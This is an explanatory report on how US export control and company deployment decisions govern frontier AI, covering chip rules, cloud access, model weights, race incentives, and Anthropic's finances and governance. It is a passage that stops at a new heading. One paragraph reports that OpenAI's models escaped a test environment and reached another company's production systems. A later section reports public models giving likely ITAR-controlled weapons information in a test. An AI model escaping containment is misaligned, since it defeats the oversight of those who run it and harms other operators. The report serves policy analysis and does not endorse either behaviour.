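# Controlling the export and release of frontier AI built by profit-seeking companies

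## What do export control and deployment control cover, and what law do they rest on?

Export control is the body of law a state uses to limit sending goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign places and foreign persons. It developed around weapons and "dual-use" items, which have civilian uses but would also help an army, a weapons programme or a terrorist group. Deployment control is a newer and looser idea that covers any limit a company or government puts on whether an AI model is released, who can use it, and with what safeguards. In AI, both come up mainly over frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available at a given time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI in China.

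In the United States, export control rests on a statute and extensive regulations, backed by licensing officers and penalties, while deployment control has rested mostly on company policy and voluntary arrangements between companies and the government. Because most of the leading AI developers and AI chip designers are American, American law strongly affects who gets the technology anywhere in the world.

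### Five things a government might control

Chips are the most tangible of the five. Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised processors connected in a data centre. A designer such as Nvidia sells the chips, a manufacturer builds them into servers, and a cloud company or developer ends up owning them. A transfer occurs when chips cross a border, or when their owner or use changes inside a foreign country. *Double-edged tech*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that a physical resource is easier to trace than data, algorithms or models, which people can share effortlessly.

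Renting computing power means paying for time on those chips while the data centre's owner keeps them. The customer, who may be on another continent, sends in data and programs and gets results back. This is a common arrangement, and OpenAI trained its own models on Microsoft's machines.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer stores them in a large file on its own servers or its cloud provider's. Selling, publishing or stealing the weights creates a copy that the developer cannot recall, and whoever holds that copy can remove the safeguards and retrain the model. American regulators first tried to license exports of weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which has since been rescinded. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶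 computational operations.

With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet. Customers send requests through a chat window or through an API, an interface that connects their own software to the model. The developer can refuse a request or close an account.

The last category is the model's outputs, which are the text, code or designs it sends back. The developer's system produces them, and the user then has them permanently. Most are of no interest to any government, but some could be instructions for making a controlled item.

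A buyer blocked at one of these points can often get much of the benefit at the next. A company that cannot buy chips may rent them, train a model on them, and take the weights home. Under the 2025 rule, a cloud provider whose customer did this risked aiding and abetting a violation. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to find out whether the customer meant to export the trained model and to apply for a licence if the rule required one.

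### How the American system works

The governing statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, or ECRA. Its text in the United States Code, *Export Control Reform* (2019), applies to "items", which are commodities, software and technology. Technology means information, tangible or not, that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The Act covers exports from the United States. It also still applies after an item has left the country, to reexport from one foreign country to another and to in-country transfer, which is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country.

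The same statute directs officials to consider the commercial effects of controls, so a company that objects to a control because of lost sales is using an argument Congress wrote into the law. Its policy statement allows controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy of the United States". It treats the competitiveness of American companies in world markets as part of national security, and states that controls imposed by one country alone tend to be less effective for items widely available from foreign sellers.

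The detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers. The core of the EAR is the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a number such as 3A001. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components; a D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology. Each entry lists the reasons for control, which together with the destination country determine whether the seller needs a licence. Most ordinary goods are not on the list, and sellers can usually export them without a licence.

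Exports are also subject to end-user controls, which depend on who receives the item, and end-use controls, which depend on what it will be used for. The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, a published list of foreign parties to whom sellers may not ship specified items without a licence. End-use controls cover missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and military intelligence. Either type of control can apply to an item that would not otherwise need a licence. Many of these rules depend on what the seller knows. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, so a seller who has good reason to suspect it counts as knowing it.

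An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) counts as a release any inspection, conversation or written exchange that reveals the technology. An engineer on a work visa who reads a controlled chip design in California has therefore received an export. The rule exempts US permanent residents, but it covers many of the foreign engineers whom AI developers employ.

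BIS can also impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule. ECRA lets the Commerce Department tell a person, "individually by specific notice", that a licence is necessary, in what lawyers call an is-informed letter. For emerging technologies, the statute sets out an interagency process with public notice and comment, but it permits interim controls by letter. A letter is quick, and it can bind one company without binding its competitors. The Commerce Department used one in June 2026 to put two Anthropic models that were already deployed under export control.

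Other states have comparable systems. The EU has Regulation 2021/821, and 42 countries take part in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which maintains common lists of dual-use goods. The Centre for Future Generations surveyed the main multilateral frameworks and found that none explicitly classed advanced AI models as dual-use.

### One chip sale, from order to licence

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders Nvidia H200 processors from an American distributor. The H200 is a powerful AI chip, though no longer the newest.

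The distributor begins with classification. The H200 is a finished electronic part, so it belongs among the entries that begin 3A, and its performance puts it in the advanced computing group. For that group, a destination in China triggers a licence requirement. Moving the delivery to a subsidiary in, say, Singapore would not help. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that the requirement follows the headquarters of the buyer's parent company. (D:5 is the EAR's group of countries under an American arms embargo, and it includes China.)

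Next the distributor checks the parties and the purpose. It checks whether the buyer, or anyone else in the chain, is on the Entity List, and looks for any sign that a military-intelligence customer is behind the order. Either finding could stop the sale, whatever the chip.

Filing an application is free. Other agencies take part in the decision, and Congress said in ECRA that it should generally come within 30 days, though this deadline isn't binding. BIS must also consider the defence industrial base and refuse any export that would significantly harm it, for example by causing a shortage of a part that the Pentagon is likely to buy.

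Until January 2026, BIS reviewed such applications under a "presumption of denial". In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it moved the H200, its equivalents and lesser chips to case-by-case review for China and Macau, but the distributor still has to apply for a licence. To qualify for case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the applicant must certify that American supply is sufficient, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and show checks on its customer and on remote use.

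BIS then approves, approves with conditions, or refuses with reasons. It can suspend or revoke the licence later. If the Shanghai company hands the chips to another Chinese firm, that is an in-country transfer and needs its own authorisation. If the company keeps the chips but lets the other firm use them remotely, the older law is much less clear.

### Why remote use was long held not to be an export

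In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to cloud computing, the business of storing customers' data and running their programs. BIS (2009) answered that selling computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider would be exporting, however, if it sent the customer unpublished software or a technical manual.

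BIS then considered who exports the results. In the EAR an exporter is a person in the United States acting for the party that gets the main benefit of the transaction. The foreign user who gets that benefit is outside the United States, and the provider, though in the United States, does not get it. So in the ordinary case nobody was the exporter, and the provider had no duty to ask a customer's nationality. A provider still needed a licence if it knew its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, and Treasury sanctions applied separately.

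Later summaries of the opinion tend to leave out an awkward passage about an existing licence exception for computers. The exception barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, even remotely. BIS kept that bar for individual systems but dropped it for clouds on practical grounds, because nobody could tell which machine a given user was using. The EAR could therefore restrict remote use, at least as a condition on exported hardware.

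Two more opinions built on the first. In January 2011 BIS considered whether a provider makes a deemed export when foreign technicians who maintain its servers might see customers' controlled files. It reasoned that the provider was not an exporter and so could not be making a deemed export either. The lawyer Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that a person who shows controlled technology to a foreigner is a deemed exporter without being an exporter in the usual sense. He seems right on the text of the rule, but the opinion stood. In November 2014 BIS considered software that customers run on the provider's server without downloading it. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software, and therefore no basis for a licence, but added that there "may be export of technology in this context". That reservation matters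 a good deal more for a system that writes technical explanations than it did for most business software in 2014.

DeButts (2014), a practitioner's summary of the three opinions, called them an effective safe harbour for cloud companies, but noted that the companies still had to screen customers and answer for their own exports. The industry relied on this safe harbour for well over a decade, and all three opinions were still on BIS's public list, *Advisory Opinions*, in May 2026. By then the customers included Chinese AI companies renting, in third countries, advanced American chips that they could not have bought.

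The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, as it already does their export, reexport and transfer, with matching licences and penalties (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate had not passed its version by 17 November 2026. On that date, ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* relayed a CNBC report that Nvidia had been telling customers the bill could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action. If the bill is not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to start again in the next one.

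There is decent but inconclusive evidence that BIS needs the new law. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, takes the bill's existence as a sign that Congress thinks current powers fall short. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS itself lobbied for the bill, apparently because it also thought its powers fell short. But legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already has. In November 2026, without waiting for the bill, BIS issued an interim rule restricting remote access through overseas data centres, on authority that WilmerHale's lawyers regard as unclear.

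### Outputs as controlled technical data

The rules on technical information assume a transfer like an engineer emailing a drawing, where the drawing already exists, a specialist can classify it, and the sender knows who will open it. A hosted model breaks all three assumptions because it generates new information on request, for users who may be identified only by an email address.

The information a model produces can itself be within the law. The EAR and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's stricter rules for military items, both define controlled information by its content, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Researchers at the Law Reform Institute tested this in practice with an expert who had done classification work for the State Department, and reported the results in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control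 Agencies*. They asked public models from four leading American developers plain questions, without using tricks to get around safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one weapons category that would likely count as ITAR-controlled. The finding is a proof of concept. Nobody built anything to see whether the answers were correct, and the institute withheld the categories for security reasons, so outsiders cannot easily check the judgement.

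If such an answer goes to a user in China, the researchers say the developer is the exporter, at least where the same company trains and hosts the model, because it decides who gets access and what the safeguards are. This is in tension with the 2009 opinion, which held that a cloud provider is not the exporter of data resulting from a customer's use of its machines. But the cloud provider in that opinion did not see the program the customer was running, whereas an AI company supplies the program that produces the content. Neither BIS nor the State Department had given authoritative guidance when the researchers wrote. The question matters to developers because civil liability for export violations is strict, and a user's deception would not automatically excuse the company.

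Both the EAR and the ITAR exempt published information. Because models learn mostly from public text, this exemption covers many of their answers, probably most. But a model can combine scattered public facts into a design that no one has published, and a reply to one user is not itself a publication. The ITAR exemption is also narrower, so a source can qualify as public under the EAR but not under the ITAR.

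Compliance is even harder. Classifying one document can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the reader's nationality and location. The same paragraph may go freely to a Canadian in Canada, need a licence for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. A model cannot verify these details, and users can lie about them. Blocking every topic the regulations touch would rule out much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing. It would make the product far less useful to honest engineers, while foreign models would still answer their questions. The researchers recommend strict expectations for the most dangerous fields and looser ones elsewhere. This is a sensible start, but someone in government would have to decide which fields are most dangerous.

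The problem is easier to manage inside the companies. Foreign employees who query an unreleased model, which may lack its final safeguards, may receive deemed exports. Universities and defence contractors already handle that risk with written technology control plans, which set out who may see what and provide for access logs.

### Whether to release, and who decides

Export control governs who receives a technology. It applies when the technology crosses a border, goes to a foreign person, or is destined for a forbidden buyer or use abroad. Apart from some rules on Americans who support weapons programmes, ECRA gives the government no power over a model that an American company sells to Americans, even if the model can, say, find and exploit flaws in hospital software. Deployment control covers such sales, including whether the model should be released to anyone yet and under what conditions.

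The Mondaq analysis includes an example from June 2026 that shows the difference. An American developer previewed the capabilities of its new generation of models to the government. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It described the arrangement as a short-term step towards wider availability. No licence was involved, and the restriction did not depend on the partners' nationality. The two kinds of control can still overlap in practice. When the Commerce Department's letter barred foreign access to Anthropic's models that same month, the company said it could not separate foreign users on short notice and switched the models off for everyone.

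Frontier AI differs from older dangerous technologies in who holds it first. American law has long treated the most sensitive goods under separate regimes. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists defence articles and nuclear materials alongside the dual-use goods that ECRA covers. A company needs a government licence merely to possess enriched uranium, long before it tries to sell any abroad. For fighter aircraft, the government is the customer. It writes the specification, pays for much of the development and can say no through its contract.

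Private investors pay for a frontier model. Its developer needs no federal licence to train or keep it, and is usually the first to learn what it can do. Once there is a product to sell, the government can forbid its sale to foreigners or attach conditions to the sale. Before then, a company that needs the revenue decides what to build, when it is ready and how widely to offer it.

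## Why would a company seeking profit resist or weaken control?

Even an AI company run by careful people can release a model too early, because the company earns the income from a release, while outsiders suffer most of the damage if it goes wrong. Rivals, investors and influence over government can add to the pressure to release. Profit also gives companies some reasons to want controls, and a few developers have unusual legal structures that are supposed to limit the influence of profit on their decisions.

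### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a finished model. The release would bring in a profit of V. With probability p, it would also lead to harm of size H, say because criminals use the model to shut down hospitals. The company bears only a share b of that harm, through losses such as court damages and lost customers. If it cares only about profit, it releases the model whenever V is greater than b × p × H.

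To use invented numbers, suppose a release would gain the company $1 billion (V) and has a 1% chance (p) of causing $500 billion in harm (H), of which the company would bear 5% (b). The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's share is only $0.25 billion, which is less than its gain, so it releases. It would hold back only if it bore more than a fifth of the harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this mismatch as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and each of these conditions lowers b. In one of its examples, people use an AI system to make intimate images of someone without consent, and the victim suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts.

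The formula leaves out the benefits to users, because V is only what the company earns. A model that finds software flaws may save a hospital far more than the hospital pays for it. If users in the example gained more than $4 billion beyond what they paid, releasing would be right for society too. A company that ignores those gains can also make the opposite mistake of withholding a model that would leave the public better off.

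The company is also usually deciding whether to delay release for, say, three more months of testing, rather than not releasing the model at all. If the testing would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, it is worth $2.5 billion to everyone together but only $125 million to the company. The company will therefore skip the testing if the delay costs it more than $125 million. Finally, nobody knows p for a new model, and the company that estimates it also wants to sell the model.

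### What rivals add

A company that holds a model back for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much this kind of pressure can reduce safety.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*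 (2021) restates the model for firms, where enmity is roughly the part of the prize that a loser doesn't get.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes its own victory riskier by ε, but it wins only 1/n of the time, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams cut safety until the gain and the loss balance, at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, they choose full safety.

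Safety falls as the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e) rises. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it expects to lose less from its own recklessness. Greater enmity gives each team more to gain from beating the others. A high μ raises safety, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Knowing about rivals can raise the risk too. If all capabilities are public, the leading team only has to stay ahead of the second. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, so in a close race it takes almost no precautions. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2:

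| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

One exception is that adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Another exception is that public information can be safer than private information when both μ and e are low.

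In the model, the most capable team always wins if safety levels are equal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a version with two competing states. They found that making capabilities public is usually safer than keeping them private, because a side that learns it is far behind tends to compete less. The earlier result holds only when a small lead almost decides the race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, similarly found that a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up.

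The present market looks more like a close race among several developers than a lopsided one. According to the OECD, the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and each stays in that group for only a few months. But this turnover also means a company can fall behind and come back, so a few months' delay may hurt it less than a winner-takes-all model implies.

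*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model of firms developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race towards AGI even though reaching it has negative expected value for them.

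Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two causes of racing. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, as in the release formula, and each wants to reach the commercial prize first. In his example, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. He takes the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present them as estimates, so the 75% isn't a forecast.

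Gan attributes 65% of the gap in risk to the contest for the prize when he averages over the order in which he removes the two causes, or 44% if he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe. Making each lab pay for its share of the danger would therefore help but leave a good part of the problem. One lab slowing down alone also does much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly in response.

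Firms can sometimes slow down without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other's progress. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leader gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. The firms race if the hazard is low, but if it is high, they can hold back out of self-interest, and racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. At hazard levels in between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Holding back gets harder if a firm can build up capabilities in secret before deploying them, because it can then gain a large lead before its rival responds.

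*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop for good. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point. If they learn of a stop slowly, or neither trusts the other to be rational, they may race until disaster. When trust is moderate, learning somewhat faster can backfire because each firm waits for the other to stop first.

This can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' work because transparency could help or hurt, depending on what it reveals. A company that learns a rival is close behind is tempted to cut corners, but if it learns the rival has stopped, it can more safely stop too.

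There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' taste for risk did not significantly predict whether they chose unsafe development, after accounting for who was ahead and what had happened so far. Their position in the race and their rivals' moves mattered more. This suggests that replacing reckless managers with cautious ones wouldn't be enough to prevent unsafe development, although the experiment was an idealised game and executives with lawyers and boards may act differently.

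### How money makes delay expensive

A frontier developer signs contracts for computing power years in advance and plans to pay for it with income from models it hasn't built yet. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of leading-edge models grows two to three and a half times a year. It links the need to fund this growth to the companies' habit of releasing one small improvement after another.

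Anthropic is a well-documented case. It announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a public share offering, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 26 October. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* covers the company's revenue, Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* covers its cash and the planned offering, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* covers its largest contracts. The total for computing comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

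| Anthropic | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | $386 million | Confirmed in filing | Financial Express |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Confirmed in filing | Financial Express |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Confirmed in filing | Financial Express |
| Operating loss, first half of 2026 | $693 million | Confirmed in filing | Financial Express |
| Cash on 30 June 2026 | $112.4 billion | Confirmed in filing | Mint |
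| Amazon contract, to April 2036 | At least $110 billion | Confirmed in filing | Hindustan Times |
| SpaceXAI contracts, into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | Confirmed in filing | Hindustan Times |
| All computing commitments | About $800 billion | Commentator's reading of filing | Mowshowitz |
| Planned share sale | About $100 billion | Reported | Mint |
| Expected company value | $1.5–2 trillion | Reported, from unnamed people | Mint |

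The SpaceXAI contracts alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Its average monthly revenue in the first half of the year was about $2.7 billion. Revenue was growing fast, but the company needs that growth to continue. Most revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so Anthropic earns nothing from a model it withholds or switches off. Five customers bring in about a quarter of revenue, and they could move some of their work to a rival.

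Still, Anthropic has enough money that it doesn't have to release every model it builds. The $80.7 billion net loss in many headlines was mostly an accounting effect of the company's rising value. With its cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments, it could probably afford to hold one model back for several months while it kept selling the older ones. The delay would mainly slow its growth, and so lower the price investors will pay for its shares.

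A public listing makes this cost visible every trading day. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI's filing would be public before Anthropic set its share price, which would let investors compare the two. A company that delays a model while its rival ships one would have to explain the delay to shareholders. But a public company also has to describe its risks to them, and Anthropic told investors in its filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

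### What companies know and how they lobby

Officials who want to estimate the danger themselves have to start from what the developer tells them, because the developer usually designs and runs the first tests. Companies were the first to announce much of what the public knows about dangerous abilities. In November 2025 Anthropic revealed that a state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

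Outsiders can't easily judge such announcements. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some are marketing scare tactics, known as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". A model that alarms governments can sound more worth buying. They also object to the story that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", because it draws attention away from the people who had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. So a company may exaggerate what its model can do while playing down its own part in an accident.

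Public institutes can check some of this. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and compared them with those of leading closed models. But an institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees or a law requires access.

Companies also spend money on politics. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Donald Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million, as did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched an election fund called Leading the Future. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates it considers pro-AI.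 Meta has set up two election funds. These donations are separate from what companies spend on lobbying officials, and the amounts don't show what the donors got in return.

The argument that America must beat China in AI has been useful to companies on opposite sides of the debate over chip exports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses it to call for tighter controls, and officials in the Biden administration reasoned in much the same way. Nvidia, on the other side, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

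Other companies have used the same argument against rules at home. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and gave the rivalry as a reason for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. As early as 2017, according to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch.

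Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) also found that the "beat China" message came largely from inside the industry. Each company's version tends to match what it sells. Anthropic would lose little from a ban on chip sales, while Nvidia would lose a market. Transformer makes a fair case that Beijing's main AI plan is about using AI across the economy and never mentions AGI, and that Chinese developers invest far less than American ones. But the companies' interests don't make their message false. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so the commercial competition is real even if a race to AGI is not. Transformer also has an interest, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, as the article acknowledges.

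### When profit favours control

In the release formula, the company loses only a small part of the harm. A valuable company may lose much more. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and a disaster would destroy it, a 1% chance of that disaster costs its shareholders $15 billion in expectation. That is fifteen times the profit in the example, so releasing no longer pays. This is why the firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models sometimes stop on their own. The argument fails for harms that nobody can trace to a particular company, and for a company near bankruptcy, which has little to lose. It is also weaker if a rival would probably cause the same disaster anyway.

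Business customers can reward caution too. By the end of September 2026 Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year. A bank or hospital may well leave a developer whose model leaks its data or deletes its records. The Civitas Institute, a think tank, argues that this pressure works when buyers understand the risks, and that disclosure rules such as California's SB 53 are helping. But customers mostly look after themselves, so they have much less reason to leave over a model that is excellent at accounting and also helps a stranger make a pathogen. Liability law and fines would have to raise b for harms of that kind.

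Companies also want to stop rivals from copying them. Guarding model weights and closing suspicious accounts protects a developer's investment, and may also keep a dangerous tool from hostile users. Rivals can also copy a model by training their own on its outputs, which is called distillation, so developers have a further reason to watch who uses their service. Concern about copying makes developers likely to support controls on theft and on access by foreign competitors, but it gives them no reason to turn away a dangerous customer who pays and doesn't compete with them.

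Large companies may welcome regulation if it burdens smaller ones. An audit that costs $20 million, say, is a minor expense for Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents and their profits, and the Civitas Institute shares this worry. So a large developer's support for regulation isn't proof that it puts safety first. It matters whether the rules it wants would limit its own most profitable products or mostly keep competitors out.

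A company can refuse to slow down alone and still sincerely want a rule that slows everyone. In Gan's example, the labs as a group do best at the much slower pace, even before counting the harm to the public. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that it will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

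### Do public-benefit structures change decisions?

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit, which is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. This gives directors legal room to give up some profit for safety. But this duty doesn't set an amount of profit they should give up, and directors who release a risky model could argue that its benefits outweighed the danger. Axios suggested that the structure might lead some investors to pay less for the shares, so some may expect it to cost money.

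The Long-Term Benefit Trust is, at least formally, a stronger check. Its trustees are supposed to be independent and have no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of stock that carries no right to profits but generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. A board chosen this way could delay a release that shareholders wanted.

But the founders keep a great deal of power. When the company goes public, a vehicle owned by the seven co-founders will receive one share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and that the Trust would take charge only after enough founders had left. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Outside shareholders will therefore find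 it hard to force a release on the company, but it is much less certain that anyone inside can stop a release the founders want.

The evidence from actual decisions is limited. The Trust is not publicly known to have blocked a release, though it may have influenced some in private. Anthropic already had the Trust and its public-benefit status when it weakened its pledge to pause development in February 2026. Even a cautious decision would be hard to credit to the structure, because the founders who designed the company still run it.

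There is no public record of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation stopping a release either. The best-known test of the nonprofit's control was over who should lead the company. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman returned and most of the directors who had voted him out were gone. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its employees.

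## How have chip controls fared when the seller wants the sale?

If nobody inside a company can reliably stop a sale its leaders want, the limit has to come from outside. The United States has tried this longest with chips. It has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, while Nvidia, which designs most of them, has looked for lawful ways to keep selling there.

### The first limits and the chips built to fit under them

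BIS released the first controls on 7 October 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one aim as strangling China's AI industry by cutting off its access to high-end chips. It argues that banning sales to military buyers alone would not have been enough, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the army access to the best commercial AI. So the controls also covered ordinary internet companies, which were good customers of Nvidia.

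The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The link-speed test made some sense, because chips sit idle during training when the links between them are slow. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. Within weeks Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, with the same processing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second. It later did the same with the newer H100, producing the H800.

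Both chips were legal, although BIS itself said such chips provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a CSIS report reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults BIS for relying on link speed, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. BIS had also underestimated how far a developer could get with many weaker chips. Some Chinese companies got around the limit altogether. iFlyTek, a speech-technology company, rented access to A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

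A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap. As Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains, the update dropped link speed as a test and relied on total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and if a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which is above the main limit of 4,800. BIS set lower limits for chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, so that designers couldn't avoid the limits by selling several small chips in place of a large one.

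Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 was just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. That was only 15% of the H100's TPP, so the H20 was a poor chip for training. But a chip running a trained model for users spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, and the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100. Chinese companies could therefore still buy a good chip for running models under the rule.

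Nvidia broke no law in any of this. A published numerical limit helps companies plan their business, but it also gives engineers a target to design for. Nvidia designed around BIS's first limit in about a month, and BIS took a year to replace that limit.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

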